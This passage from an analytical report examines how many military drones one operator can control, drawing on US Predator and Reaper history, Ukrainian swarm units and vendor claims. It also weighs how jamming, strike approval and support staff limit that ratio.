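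Colombi set the model's overload threshold at the workload that a pilot with one aircraft exceeds 10 percent of the time on a "dynamic" mission, which has heavy communications and little time to act. He then simulated a pilot flying quiet surveillance missions in which one aircraft ran into a single short dynamic event. Workload was above the threshold 5.9 percent of the time with two aircraft and 29.3 percent with four, and the peak was nearly twice as high with four. In a four-hour shift, that is 14 minutes of overload with two aircraft and 70 minutes with four.

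So two aircraft looked manageable on quiet missions, but four did not. On dynamic missions, even a pilot with a single aircraft spends 10 percent of the time above the threshold. Colombi concluded that demanding tasks limit how many aircraft a pilot can control even when those tasks are rare, and that automation does not necessarily lower the peaks. One reason is that much of the work is communication, which an autopilot doesn't handle. A pilot with one aircraft already had two radios, three telephones and about six chat windows.

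The model leaves out the time it takes to keep track of several aircraft, because Colombi found such "invisible" tasks difficult to model, so its estimate of the workload with four aircraft is probably too low. The model appeared after the Air Force had gone back to treating the system as a test, so it can't have caused that decision, though pilots may already have met the problem it describes.

Schwartz gave a different explanation for the Air Force's slow progress with automation. He said that sensors had to come before other capabilities when troops were "going through doors and windows". The service could make only so many modifications to its Predators, and better cameras helped soldiers immediately. He was responding to a former Pentagon official who had criticized the Air Force for not giving its Predators automatic landing, so he had a reason to present the delay as a sensible choice.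 Still, as chief of staff he publicly called one crew per aircraft Neanderthal, and that remark gives little support to the idea that the leadership wanted to keep the arrangement out of caution.

The growth of the force may also have left little time to adopt a new way of flying. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a lecture from early 2010, Coombs, then head of the Predator and Reaper programme office, said the service had been in "surge" mode for over two years. It had planned for 21 Predator patrols by 2010 but reached 31 in December 2008. By the time of the lecture it was flying 38 patrols with Predators and Reapers combined, and it planned to increase this to 50 and then 65. Such a shortage of pilots is a strong reason to share them among aircraft, but training them on a new console takes them away from patrols.

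Four years later the U.S. Air Force still lacked the equipment to share pilots among aircraft in transit, the easiest part of the flight. Its *RPA Vector* (2014) notes that crews could spend several hours controlling each aircraft on its way to the target area. It calls for a new workstation from which one crew could monitor several aircraft during this phase, and describes multi-aircraft control as "mission and environment dependent". Low priority for control software explains the lack of this workstation better than limited attention does, because a drone on a long, straight flight rarely needs help.

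The strike-approval explanation fits poorly with Predator and Reaper operations through early 2017. Slides published by the Mitchell Institute (2021) show that fewer than 2 percent of Predator and Reaper flights used weapons before 2010. The share for the Reaper was 6 percent in 2010 and 31 percent in the first months of 2017. If approvals had kept the number of aircraft per crew low, crews should have controlled several aircraft when strikes were rare and fewer as strikes became common, but one aircraft per crew was normal throughout.

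Strikes would seldom have overlapped even in 2017. If each flight lasts 16 hours and 31 percent of flights include a strike that takes the pilot an hour, a pilot controlling four aircraft would have two strikes under way at once about 0.2 percent of the time. This estimate leaves out the strikes that crews prepared and then called off, and the hours they spent following people beforehand. Those hours of close surveillance explain the low ratio better than the approval itself does.

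Jamming, which these aircraft rarely faced, explains even less.

### Three Reapers for half an hour

On 6 December 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator from a special operations wing in New Mexico flew three Reapers for about 30 minutes. An Air Force Special Operations Command photo caption (AFSOC, 2023) calls this the first attempt to operate several remote aircraft from a single point of control. It may have been the first for the command or the Reaper, but the 2005 flights show it wasn't the Air Force's first.

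The important change was that the aircraft now shared a sensor operator as well as a pilot. In 2006, one pilot and four sensor operators flew four Predators (1.25 people per aircraft). In 2023, a crew of two flew three Reapers for half an hour (0.67 people per aircraft).

The crew had little to do while controlling the Reapers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, other stations launched and landed the aircraft, and the crew took control only in between, through a new common interface. The crew moved the areas where the aircraft circled, and also performed a climb and a descent. The trial was meant to imitate a typical surveillance mission, but it included no sudden event like the one that overloaded Colombi's simulated pilot. It showed that the new controls worked, but did not test what would happen if one Reaper found a target while another had engine trouble.

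The same article describes a change that affected support work instead. In July 2023, student operators in New Mexico launched, flew and landed two Reapers in North Dakota entirely by satellite, using automatic take-off and landing. As the support-work explanation predicts, this saves airfield staff but does not raise the ratio. A lot of support work remains. The head of the special operations command said that one Reaper orbit still took over 150 people.

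### Three drones and three people in Ukraine

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and uses up drones by the thousand, so caution should limit the number of drones per operator less there than in the US Air Force. The best-known attempt to raise that number uses software from Swarmer, whose drones once overloaded their own network. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, says the typical mission uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, which may carry up to 25 small bombs each.

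The crew also has three members: a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator marks a target zone, orders strikes based on the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. The drones decide which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery power and remaining bombs. The operator can message the drones only once a minute, so nobody steers them by hand.

Before this, such a mission took nine people, according to Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. Svitlyk (2025) reports in *Ukraine Deploys Swarms of Autonomous Drones* that the nine people controlled three drones. The software therefore cut the crew by two-thirds, from three people per drone to one. But most cheap drones in Ukraine already have one pilot each, not counting other crew.

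The operator controls three drones, well below what the software can handle. As of 2025, Swarmer had designed the software for up to 690 drones, tested it with up to 25, and was preparing a test with 100. Svitlyk says the 100-drone test had already taken place, but this is doubtful because *Drone Swarms Go to War* draws on the same Wall Street Journal report and describes the test as still planned.

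Newer figures show more use but no larger crews or swarms in combat. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, up from the 70,000 that Kupriienko claimed in September 2025. Neither figure separates swarms from flights by a single drone. The upper limit was still 690 in May 2026, and Kupriienko conceded that cooperative autonomy had not become widespread. His concession is credible because he made it weeks after Swarmer sold shares to the public for about $15 million, when a bolder claim would have served the company better.

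The drop from 25 drones in tests to three in combat could reflect either a limit on the operator or how few drones the mission needs. Two bombers can carry 50 small bombs between them, and a commander who wants to hit one trench has no use for 22 more drones. In that case, the gap between experiments and practice would come partly from comparing the most drones a system can handle with the fewest a job requires.

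The need for strike approval evidently does not limit each operator to one drone here. The operator still orders every strike, but two bombers carry out those orders and a third drone supplies the video. Kupriienko answers the accountability argument by saying that whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure the area contains no civilians, as with artillery. He also says that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but not when a swarm does. A commander who accepts his answer therefore has to decide more before the drones take off.

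### Five bombers for one pilot

The closest thing to a field test of the fan-out equation comes from Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones at night. Its targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, a flight of more than 25 minutes each way. A mass raid used to need a pilot for every drone. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported in September 2026, citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, that route-planning software now lets one pilot handle up to five bombers. The pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up the strike.

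If the flight takes 25 minutes each way, the drone manages alone for 50 minutes. With an assumed five minutes for the strike, the equation gives:

FO = 50/5 + 1 = 11

The unit reports five, fewer than half as many. Several things could fill the difference.

The pilot may spend more than five minutes on each bomber. The equation gives five drones if each interaction takes 12.5 minutes (50/12.5 + 1 = 5). The pilot could easily take that long by spending a few minutes over the target, checking the route, briefing the launch team and dealing with a drone that has drifted.

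Timing may matter more. The figure of eleven is based on bombers reaching their targets one after another, five minutes apart. The first and last strikes would then be 50 minutes apart, which gives the defenders time to prepare. With five bombers, the gap between first and last is 20 minutes. If the unit wants the bombers to arrive together, the last of five has to circle for 20 minutes, and it may not have enough battery left after flying for 25 minutes with a load of bombs. Jamming could lengthen the queue by putting several bombers in trouble at once, although pilots who expect this can route around known jammers.

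The limit may also have nothing to do with the pilot. Each bomber needs people to load it, change its batteries and launch it, and one position may have only five aircraft ready. Commanders may also have chosen a number that left a safety margin, which operators in most experiments did not need. Counting reloading time would widen the difference between the predicted and actual numbers, because a drone on the ground doesn't need a pilot. If reloading takes 15 minutes, the equation gives 65/5 + 1 = 14 aircraft.

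We can't tell from the available reports which of these matters most. Longer interactions and the need to strike close together seem most likely, because both follow from how a raid works. The reported five is a maximum, so the average is presumably lower. The figure comes from the unit itself and was relayed twice. LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* (2026) notes that Lasar's Group went public because it needed people and money to expand, which gives it a reason to advertise its efficiency.

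Still, this case separates explanations that can't be told apart in the Predator record. These drones are armed, they fly deep into territory where the enemy has jammers, and a person still lines up each strike. Even so, the ratio rose above one after software took over the transit flight. Time spent steering explains the change better than the other causes do. The equation's prediction was also within a factor of about two of the reported number, which is respectable for a formula developed for simulated ground robots.

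### Twice as much cargo

In November 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed that controlling drones in groups had doubled the cargo that the 108th assault battalion, known as Da Vinci's Wolves, delivered to the front in a month. LB.ua reports that the operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans a route for every drone and keeps them from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. They all appear on one screen, where the operator can switch between them with a click and take over by hand for the final stage. According to UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies*, operators take manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

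The claim is plausible but weakly supported. The ministry is developing the technology with Brave1, a government-backed group for defence start-ups, so it is evaluating its own project. It gave no starting figure, and a rise from 20 loads to 40 would mean something different from a rise from 500 to 1,000. The ministry also had no comparison group. Deliveries may have doubled because the battalion received more drones, the weather improved or the troops needed more supplies that month. A fair test would compare the battalion with a similar one that kept flying its drones one at a time on the same stretch of front, and would count the drones and people in both battalions.

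The ministry did not say how many drones each operator controlled. If the number of operators and flights per drone stayed the same, two drones each would be enough to double deliveries. But the equation would give a fan-out of six for a cargo drone that flies alone for 20 minutes and needs four minutes of manual control. If operators could handle six, something else must have limited the increase, such as the number of drones, charged batteries or people to pack the loads.

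The result also can't separate jamming from limited attention. Drones that navigate without satellites are harder to jam and need less steering, so the same improvement reduces both problems. Andrii Chulyk runs Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company that makes modules for this kind of navigation. He says in Focus.ua's *В Україні навчилися перетворювати найдешевші FPV-дрони на "суперрозумні"* that group control has long worked well on test ranges but fails under jamming. If he is right, the steering problem was solved before the jamming problem, and jamming explains some of the delay. But he sells the modules, and he gives no combat results to support his claim of more than ten drones in a group.

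### Which flights change first

The explanations differ on where ratios of aircraft to operators should rise first. If the main limit is how long aircraft can fly unattended, ratios should rise first for transit, cargo and routine reconnaissance, and last for drones that need steering all the way. If the main limit is fear of losing aircraft, ratios should rise first for the cheapest drones.

So far the order fits flying time better. Lasar's Group shares pilots among heavy bombers, which presumably cost much more than the $700 or so that Chulyk quotes for a pilot-flown night attack drone. Swarmer's typical missions also used bombers. The company turned to groups of ten or more small first-person-view drones only in late 2025, according to Kryzhanivska. Chulyk says 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance. A small camera drone can fly to its post, watch for 30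 to 40 minutes and return while the pilot only turns the camera, so one operator can run several.

The cheapest drones might also be automated last because of the price. Chulyk estimates that an attack drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. That is at least $1,300 more than a simpler drone, and the extra money is lost with every successful attack. On a bomber that survives 50 missions, a $2,000 autopilot costs $40 a mission. Armies may therefore keep using human pilots, who survive the attack, for one-way drones. Chulyk argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions, which would justify the higher price. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, another developer, prefers to add automatic target-locking to cheap existing drones, and says it makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective.

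The predicted order remains untested in the US Air Force. Transit flights were predicted to share a crew first, but the Air Force was still asking for the workstation in 2014. The 2023 trial covered simple manoeuvres in the air, and its method did not become the normal way to fly Reapers.

### Whether total staff falls as well

A higher ratio at the controls can save many people or hardly any, depending on whom it leaves out.

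| Case | Aircraft per pilot or operator | People at the controls | People per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, planned in 2006 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Reapers, trial in 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Swarmer's typical mission, 2025 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Swarmer's reported reduction in staff is the most impressive of these, because the whole mission crew shrank from nine people to three. But those figures may leave out the people who arm, launch and repair the drones.

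*Lasar's Group*, a Censor.NET article on a 2025 public interview with the Ukrainian bomber unit's commanders, reports that the unit has 1,300 members and that 90 to 100 crews prepare drones each night, which is 13 or 14 people per crew. If a raid by five crews now needs one pilot instead of five, and everyone else stays, a rough calculation gives a saving of four people out of at least 65, or about 6 percent. This is close to the saving that the staffing formula gives for a Reaper orbit. The true percentage could be higher because the 1,300 include people who are off shift or do unrelated jobs, but Ukrainian bomber units evidently need many support staff too.

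Automation can even increase the number of support staff a unit needs. Yevhen Lesin, an officer in Ukraine's 412th Nemesis uncrewed-systems brigade, expects interceptor drones that need no pilot after launch. But he warned in the Euromaidan Press article against autonomy for its own sake, because launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. Someone has to drive the robot into position, keep its batteries charged and fetch it when it breaks down. Unlike the manufacturers quoted in the same article, Lesin doesn't sell autopilots. His warning covers only one kind of launch, so it doesn't show that automation generally fails to reduce staffing, but it is a good reason to count everyone in the unit before and after a change. The defence ministry's claim about cargo would be far more informative if it had included that count.

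### Whether scarcity overcomes caution

The most obvious similarity between Ukraine and the US Air Force is a shortage of people, but it led to different results. The Air Force was short of drone crews for years, yet each crew still flew one aircraft. Byrnes surveyed 114 American drone pilots and sensor operators for an article published by the service's Air University. He wrote that the pressure on them had reached "crisis levels" and that talented people were leaving. He had no comparison group of other airmen, and some of the answers were emotional, but official staffing figures support his account.

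A shortage of people wasn't enough by itself to raise the number of drones per pilot in Ukraine either. The army was short of people long before September 2026, but most of its pilots kept flying one drone at a time. The number rose in particular units once software could fly the route. A shortage gives commanders a reason to assign several drones to one operator, but they also need drones that can fly without constant attention.

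The Air Force had some of that technology as early as 2005, so the different results may come from caution or from differences between the missions. A Ukrainian pilot who is too busy to save one of five bombers loses a machine that the unit expected to lose eventually, whereas a Reaper costs millions. Each bomber also needs its pilot only once, for a few minutes, at a predictable time, while a Predator watching a house could need its pilot at any moment and for hours. Limited attention alone could therefore account for the different results.

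Reapers in transit would be a better test, because they are expensive but need little attention. If the Air Force gave its crews a reliable workstation for those flights and remained short of pilots, but still assigned a crew to every aircraft, caution would be the best explanation left.

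## What the gap implies for claims about AI-enabled swarms

Some Ukrainian bomber pilots can now handle up to five aircraft each, according to their unit, and companies and officials expect AI to raise the number much higher. Swarm Aero, an American start-up, said when it announced new funding in March 2026 that swarms need software that lets teams control thousands of vehicles at a time. The UK Ministry of Defence says in *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* that a small number of people could direct large numbers of drones at once. Low ratios in the past don't prove such claims wrong, because AI may remove some of the causes, though it would leave others in place.

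### How AI could raise the number of drones per operator

Optimists expect AI to lengthen the time a drone can fly alone and shorten the time it needs help, the two times in the fan-out equation. The drone in the running example flies alone for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help, so one operator can handle eleven. If better software doubled the time alone and halved the help, one operator could handle 1,200/30 + 1 = 41. If each order then went to a group of ten drones, the operator could command 41 groups, or 410 drones. The size of a swarm would then depend mostly on how many drones an army could buy and launch.

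The Pentagon is paying companies to develop this kind of control. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit launched a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into tasks for a mixed fleet (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to use plain language instead of clicking through menus. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes similar research on underwater vehicles, in which one person would give a general instruction to a software agent that assigns roles across the team.

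Plain-language commands alone would help only a little. Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts, and speaking mainly shortens the last, entering the command. If that part takes 15 of the 60 seconds and speech eliminates it, fan-out rises from 11 to 600/45 + 1, or about 14. The orchestrator would save far more time if it also planned the task, for instance by choosing which drones to send when the commander asks for a watch on two bridges until dark. A misunderstanding could then send the whole group to the wrong bridges.

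Software could also take over some of the monitoring. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system, in which AI models propose actions and separate rule-based software blocks any that break fixed limits. It has coordinated teams of 200 simulated aircraft. An operator who could rely on such checks would not have to watch for every unsafe manoeuvre. But people still approve consequential actions, so strikes would still take up operators' time.

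Optimists can also point out that earlier predictions were too low. In a 2026 commentary for RUSI, the land-warfare researcher Robert Tollast cites a 2007 study that predicted people could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. He says 100 is possible today. The trial at Fort Campbell supports him on giving orders, but the robots there identified people by reading printed tags.

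### What AI would leave for people to do

Sceptics can accept that drones will fly themselves and still expect the number of drones per operator to rise slowly, because operators have other work. Suppose each drone takes 15 minutes of the operator's time every hour, five for help with flying and ten for a decision about a target. One operator can then handle 60/15 = 4 drones. If AI cuts the help with flying by four-fifths, from five minutes to one, the limit rises to 60/11, or just over five drones.

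AI-enabled swarms would still need support crews. Tollast writes that each Ukrainian operator relies on drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. He therefore considers it misleading to say that drone forces make up less than 5 percent of Ukraine's military.

Enemy jamming is another reason for doubt. The Ministry of Defence hopes its competition will produce AI models that keep swarms working when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable. This suggests that British forces do not yet have a reliable way to counter jamming.

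The optimists' best argument is that AI can shorten the decision about the target. The British companies will train their models on Ukrainian sensor data that includes more than 6 million detections of tanks, infantry and other objects. If such a model cut the decision in the example from ten minutes to two, and the help with flying still took one minute, an operator could handle 60/3 = 20 drones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far commanders should trust software to recognize a target. The optimists have a stronger case for cargo flights, which have no target.

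### The evidence behind current claims

There is no good evidence that one person has yet commanded a large swarm in combat. In July 2026 Tollast judged that current technology is best described as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", meaning software lets one person control several vehicles. He reserves the word "swarm" for groups of drones that react to new situations together and on their own, and he says nobody has used such groups on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. RUSI published this as his own view rather than the institute's. By his standard, hundreds of drones in a light show are not a swarm, because people program the whole performance in advance.

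The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator has no published ratio. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* relays a later Pentagon statement that evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload. The Pentagon plans to publish results when the competition ends. Until then, the programme is evidence of what the Pentagon wants but doesn't support any particular ratio. The competition's format is still good, because the rounds get harder and companies have to complete each one to enter the next.

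The UK's Software Defined Swarms project has flown only eight real drones. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reported in September 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with them, but did not say how many people controlled them. The first phase ended in April, according to a minister quoted by Forces News, and the Army's field trials began in May.

At a demonstration in Wales on 28 April, eight drones flew with eight human pilots. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that the pilots were a safety requirement for the demonstration. Guy Hennings Haahr of Applied Intuition UK, which led the consortium, said that a real operation would not use one pilot per drone and that a swarm's size should have no limit. The demonstration only weakly supports either claim because each drone had its own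 pilot.

The number of drones in British swarm trials has not risen steadily. In a trial described by Janes (2021), three operators managed 20 drones, or about seven each, while analysing data from the payloads. In June 2026 British, American and Australian troops launched up to six drones at once on Salisbury Plain, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. The Army used the recent Dstl trials to judge whether the drones could complete representative battlefield tasks. That may be more useful than flying a larger group, so the smaller numbers are not necessarily a step backwards.

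Auterion's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) reports a live-fire test in Florida, announced in January 2026. One operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorized the attacks, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach. Auterion sells the software, and its chief executive concluded that the "one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The test is an advance on steering each drone by hand, but three drones on a range are not enough to establish that conclusion.

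Swarm Aero's figure of 35 large aircraft per operator was reported by Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, which attributes it to information given when the company presented its Gamera drone in September 2026. It is a design figure, because the aircraft has not flown. The company's chief executive said in Shephard's *Swarm Aero eyes 2027 Gamera flight as Textron/Merlin reveal SkyCourier UX* (2026) that the company was building the prototype and aimed to fly it in 2027.

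The boldest forecast comes from Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's committee on national security, defence and intelligence. dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator* reported in December 2025 that he thought one person could control a swarm of hundreds of drones as early as 2026. The drones would patrol the ground between the two armies, report what they found and return to base stations to recharge, while a person would stay involved in decisions.

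Even quick checks would be too much for one person at that scale. If 300 drones each report one possible target an hour, and each report takes someone 30 seconds to check, the checks take 150 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy two and a half people full-time. Kostenko's idea would work with one operator only if the software dismissed most of the reports without human review.

The table sets these numbers beside the two Ukrainian cases with combat figures. In general, the numbers get smaller as the evidence gets stronger.

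| Claim | Vehicles | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Kostenko's patrol drones | Hundreds per operator | Forecast |
| GURU | Teams of 200 | Simulated |
| Swarm Aero's Gamera | 35 per operator | Designed |
| UK Software Defined Swarms | 8, number of operators unknown | Flown |
| Auterion's test in Florida | 3 per operator | Flown with live warheads |
| Lasar's Group | Up to 5 per pilot | Used in combat |
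| Swarmer | Typically 3 per operator | Used in combat |

Plans for new technologies usually exceed the results, so this pattern doesn't show that large swarms will fail. There is also an exception at Fort Campbell, where one operator commanded 174 real vehicles, though without real weapons or targets.

### What to measure when one person commands groups

Fan-out is a useful measure when each vehicle needs separate attention. When a person commands groups instead, one order can cover five drones or fifty. A company can then raise its fan-out tenfold by putting ten times as many drones in each group, even though the operator is no more capable and the extra drones may achieve nothing.

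The equation also requires a neglect time for the whole group, which depends on how many drones can be in trouble before the mission suffers. If ten drones run into trouble at random, each after an average of ten minutes, the first will do so after one minute on average and the fifth after about six and a half. A commander who needs all ten drones therefore has to return to the group more than six times as often as one who needs only six of them.

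Decisions per hour are a better measure for armed drones than the number of vehicles, because adding vehicles doesn't increase the number of decisions a person can make. Testers would also have to count mistakes, since a commander near a town would probably prefer an operator who makes ten decisions an hour without error to one who makes thirty and gets six wrong.

Someone planning the size of a unit needs to know the total labour per effect, such as a destroyed target or a delivered load. Suppose a swarm with one operator and 13 other staff destroys ten targets in three hours. That takes 14 × 3 = 42 person-hours, or 4.2 per target. If five crews of two fly one drone at a time and destroy the same ten targets in three hours, they use 30 person-hours, or 3 per target. The swarm has a much higher fan-out but uses more labour. This measure works best for cargo, because kilograms delivered are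 easier to compare than destroyed targets, which may be tanks or trucks. It is accurate only if the staff count includes support workers such as mechanics and drivers.

In a war against an enemy with good jammers, how a swarm performs after its links fail may matter most. Lockheed Martin reports that a defensive swarm under one operator kept an effective barrier against attacking drones after two of its drones temporarily lost their connections. The significance of this result depends on the swarm's size, since losing contact with two drones out of four is much harder to cope with than losing contact with two out of forty. A tougher test would cut the operator's own link for ten minutes and compare the swarm's results before and after. A swarm could do well by continuing an attack that nobody could stop, so testers should also record whether it breaks off when its orders require it to.

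### Examining the claim of 35 aircraft per operator

To judge a claimed ratio, a reader needs to know how many vehicles one person controlled at once, for how long, what the vehicles were doing, what jamming they faced, who approved their actions and how many other people were involved. Swarm Aero's claim about Gamera is worth examining because the aircraft has a wingspan of about 22 metres, slightly more than the Reaper's.

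On its website, Swarm Aero is vaguer about the number than Chip.pl, saying that its control software, Legion, lets a single operator control "dozens" of different vehicles. Singsit (2026), in *Swarm Aero unveils Gamera strike drone aimed at deterring China*, says a single operator or a small team can do this, which could mean far fewer vehicles per operator.

The best evidence for Legion comes from a US Navy exercise at Key West, Florida, in April 2026. Swarm Aero (2026) reports that the software controlled and monitored seven "unique platforms" through one interface. The company's chief executive spoke of dozens of vehicles under a single operator. Both could be true if there were several vehicles of each type, but the company gives no total. It also lists multi-user operations at sea and on land among the results, so more than one person used the software for at least part of the exercise.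 All three live shots hit their targets, but three shots are too few to rule out a true hit rate as low as 37 percent.

Gamera's planned range is more than 9,000 nautical miles. Flying that far at an assumed 200 knots would take about 45 hours, so six operators would have to take turns in eight-hour shifts. One operator would control 35 aircraft at any given moment, but the force would have to employ at least six people to maintain that ratio.

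The aircraft's task matters more. If an operator should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time, 35 aircraft share 42 minutes of the operator's attention each hour, or 72 seconds each. That may be enough during an ocean crossing, but not if even one aircraft has to watch a house continuously, as Reapers often do.

Strikes could also take far longer than 72 seconds. If 35 aircraft reach different targets at the same time and each attack needs a separate ten-minute decision, the last one waits five hours and 40 minutes for its turn. A single approval for an attack on one group of warships would avoid the queue. The results Swarm Aero lists from Key West cover everything from finding a target to assessing the damage, but not who approved the shots.

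Jamming isn't on the list either, and nobody can test Gamera itself under jamming before it flies. If a jammer affected all 35 aircraft at once and each needed one minute of help, the last would wait 34 minutes.

Most of the other people involved would be maintainers. Swarm Aero compares its approach with current large drones, which it says need up to four people each, but that figure leaves out maintenance. Deptula's breakdown of a Reaper orbit puts 55 maintainers at the overseas airfield. GAO counts three aircraft there, which works out to about 18 maintainers per aircraft. Even if Gamera needed only a quarter as many per aircraft, 35 aircraft would need about 160.

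The claim is therefore believable for aircraft crossing an ocean, but there is no evidence for it yet in combat.

### Better software or different rules

A force can also raise the number of drones per operator by changing who decides on an attack. In the sceptics' example, each drone took up five minutes of the operator's time every hour for help with flying and ten for a decision about a target. Suppose new rules let the software attack anything that fits a general description within an approved area, so the operator no longer decides on each target. The table shows the number of drones per operator, rounded down.

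| Software | Operator decides on each target | Operator does not decide on each target |
|---|---|---|
| Old, five minutes of help an hour | 4 | 12 |
| New, one minute of help an hour | 5 | 60 |

The new rules alone triple the number of drones per operator, while the new software alone adds only one drone. Together they multiply the number by 15, and a company could advertise the whole increase as the result of AI. But the targets still have to be judged, partly in advance by the commander who approves the area and otherwise by the software, so an operator may have no chance to stop the software if it mistakes a bus for a truck. Directive 3000.09 does not rule out such weapons. The British ministry promises "appropriate human involvement" instead, without setting a number.

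Testers can easily separate the effects of new software and new rules in a trial by running the new software under the old rules, then changing only the rules. If a claim gives only the combined result, a buyer can't tell how much the software has improved.

Permission to fly can change the ratio of drones to operators too. Defense Advancement's *British Army Conducts Swarming Drone Demonstration* reports that the UK's Military Aviation Authority issued its first categorization of this type for a swarm with one operator. This changed what the Army was allowed to do, not what the drones were capable of. Rules can also hide a technical gain. The eight safety pilots in Wales kept the ratio at one to one, so the demonstration could not show how many drones one person could have handled.

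American police forces have gone through a similar change. According to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues*, the Federal Aviation Administration first allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones in September 2025. It gave the New York Power Authority a similar approval in January 2026, and later approved 12 more agencies. Skydio makes the drones and sponsored the article, so it has an interest in calling this a breakthrough. Still, the approvals show that a cautious regulator will accept more than one aircraft per pilot for police work and inspections. Four is a regulatory limit, and pilots might be able to manage more with the same software.

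### Why one-way swarms may change faster

The US Air Force's slow progress with multi-aircraft control is weak evidence about swarms of one-way drones. Commanders expect to lose these drones, which don't need most of the recovery work, repairs and shifts that account for much of a Reaper's staffing.

The operator can also do most of the work before launch. Suppose one person takes five minutes to plan a route, and therefore five hours to plan 60. Software that plans all 60 in 20 minutes would let the same person prepare the attack shortly before it begins. If the drones need no help after launch, the number in the air depends on how many the launch crews can get ready.

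Tollast thinks that one operator, or one ground team, could direct tens of larger fixed-wing drones at distant targets in this way. He says there is evidence that, without such software, Russian salvos of hundreds of drones have been less efficient than smaller ones, so launching more drones is not enough. Even a salvo under one operator could respond to threats to some extent, for instance by changing route when it meets jamming. Someone would still have to check the damage afterwards, ideally with high-definition video.

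Most first-person-view drones still need someone to steer them, so making drones expendable does not by itself let one operator control more of them. One-way swarms are therefore likely to spread first against fixed targets such as fuel depots, where software can fly the whole route, and more slowly against moving vehicles or people who may be civilians.

Past experience is a better guide to drones that return. Swarm Aero is offering Gamera for a US Air Force programme with a target price of about $10 million per aircraft, according to Chip.pl, compared with $30 million to $50 million for a complete Reaper. Commanders may be more willing to lose the cheaper aircraft, but each one that survives will still need mechanics. Kostenko's patrol drones would be cheaper still, but they would have to land, recharge and take off again day and night, which would require operators working in shifts and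 people to maintain the base stations near the front.
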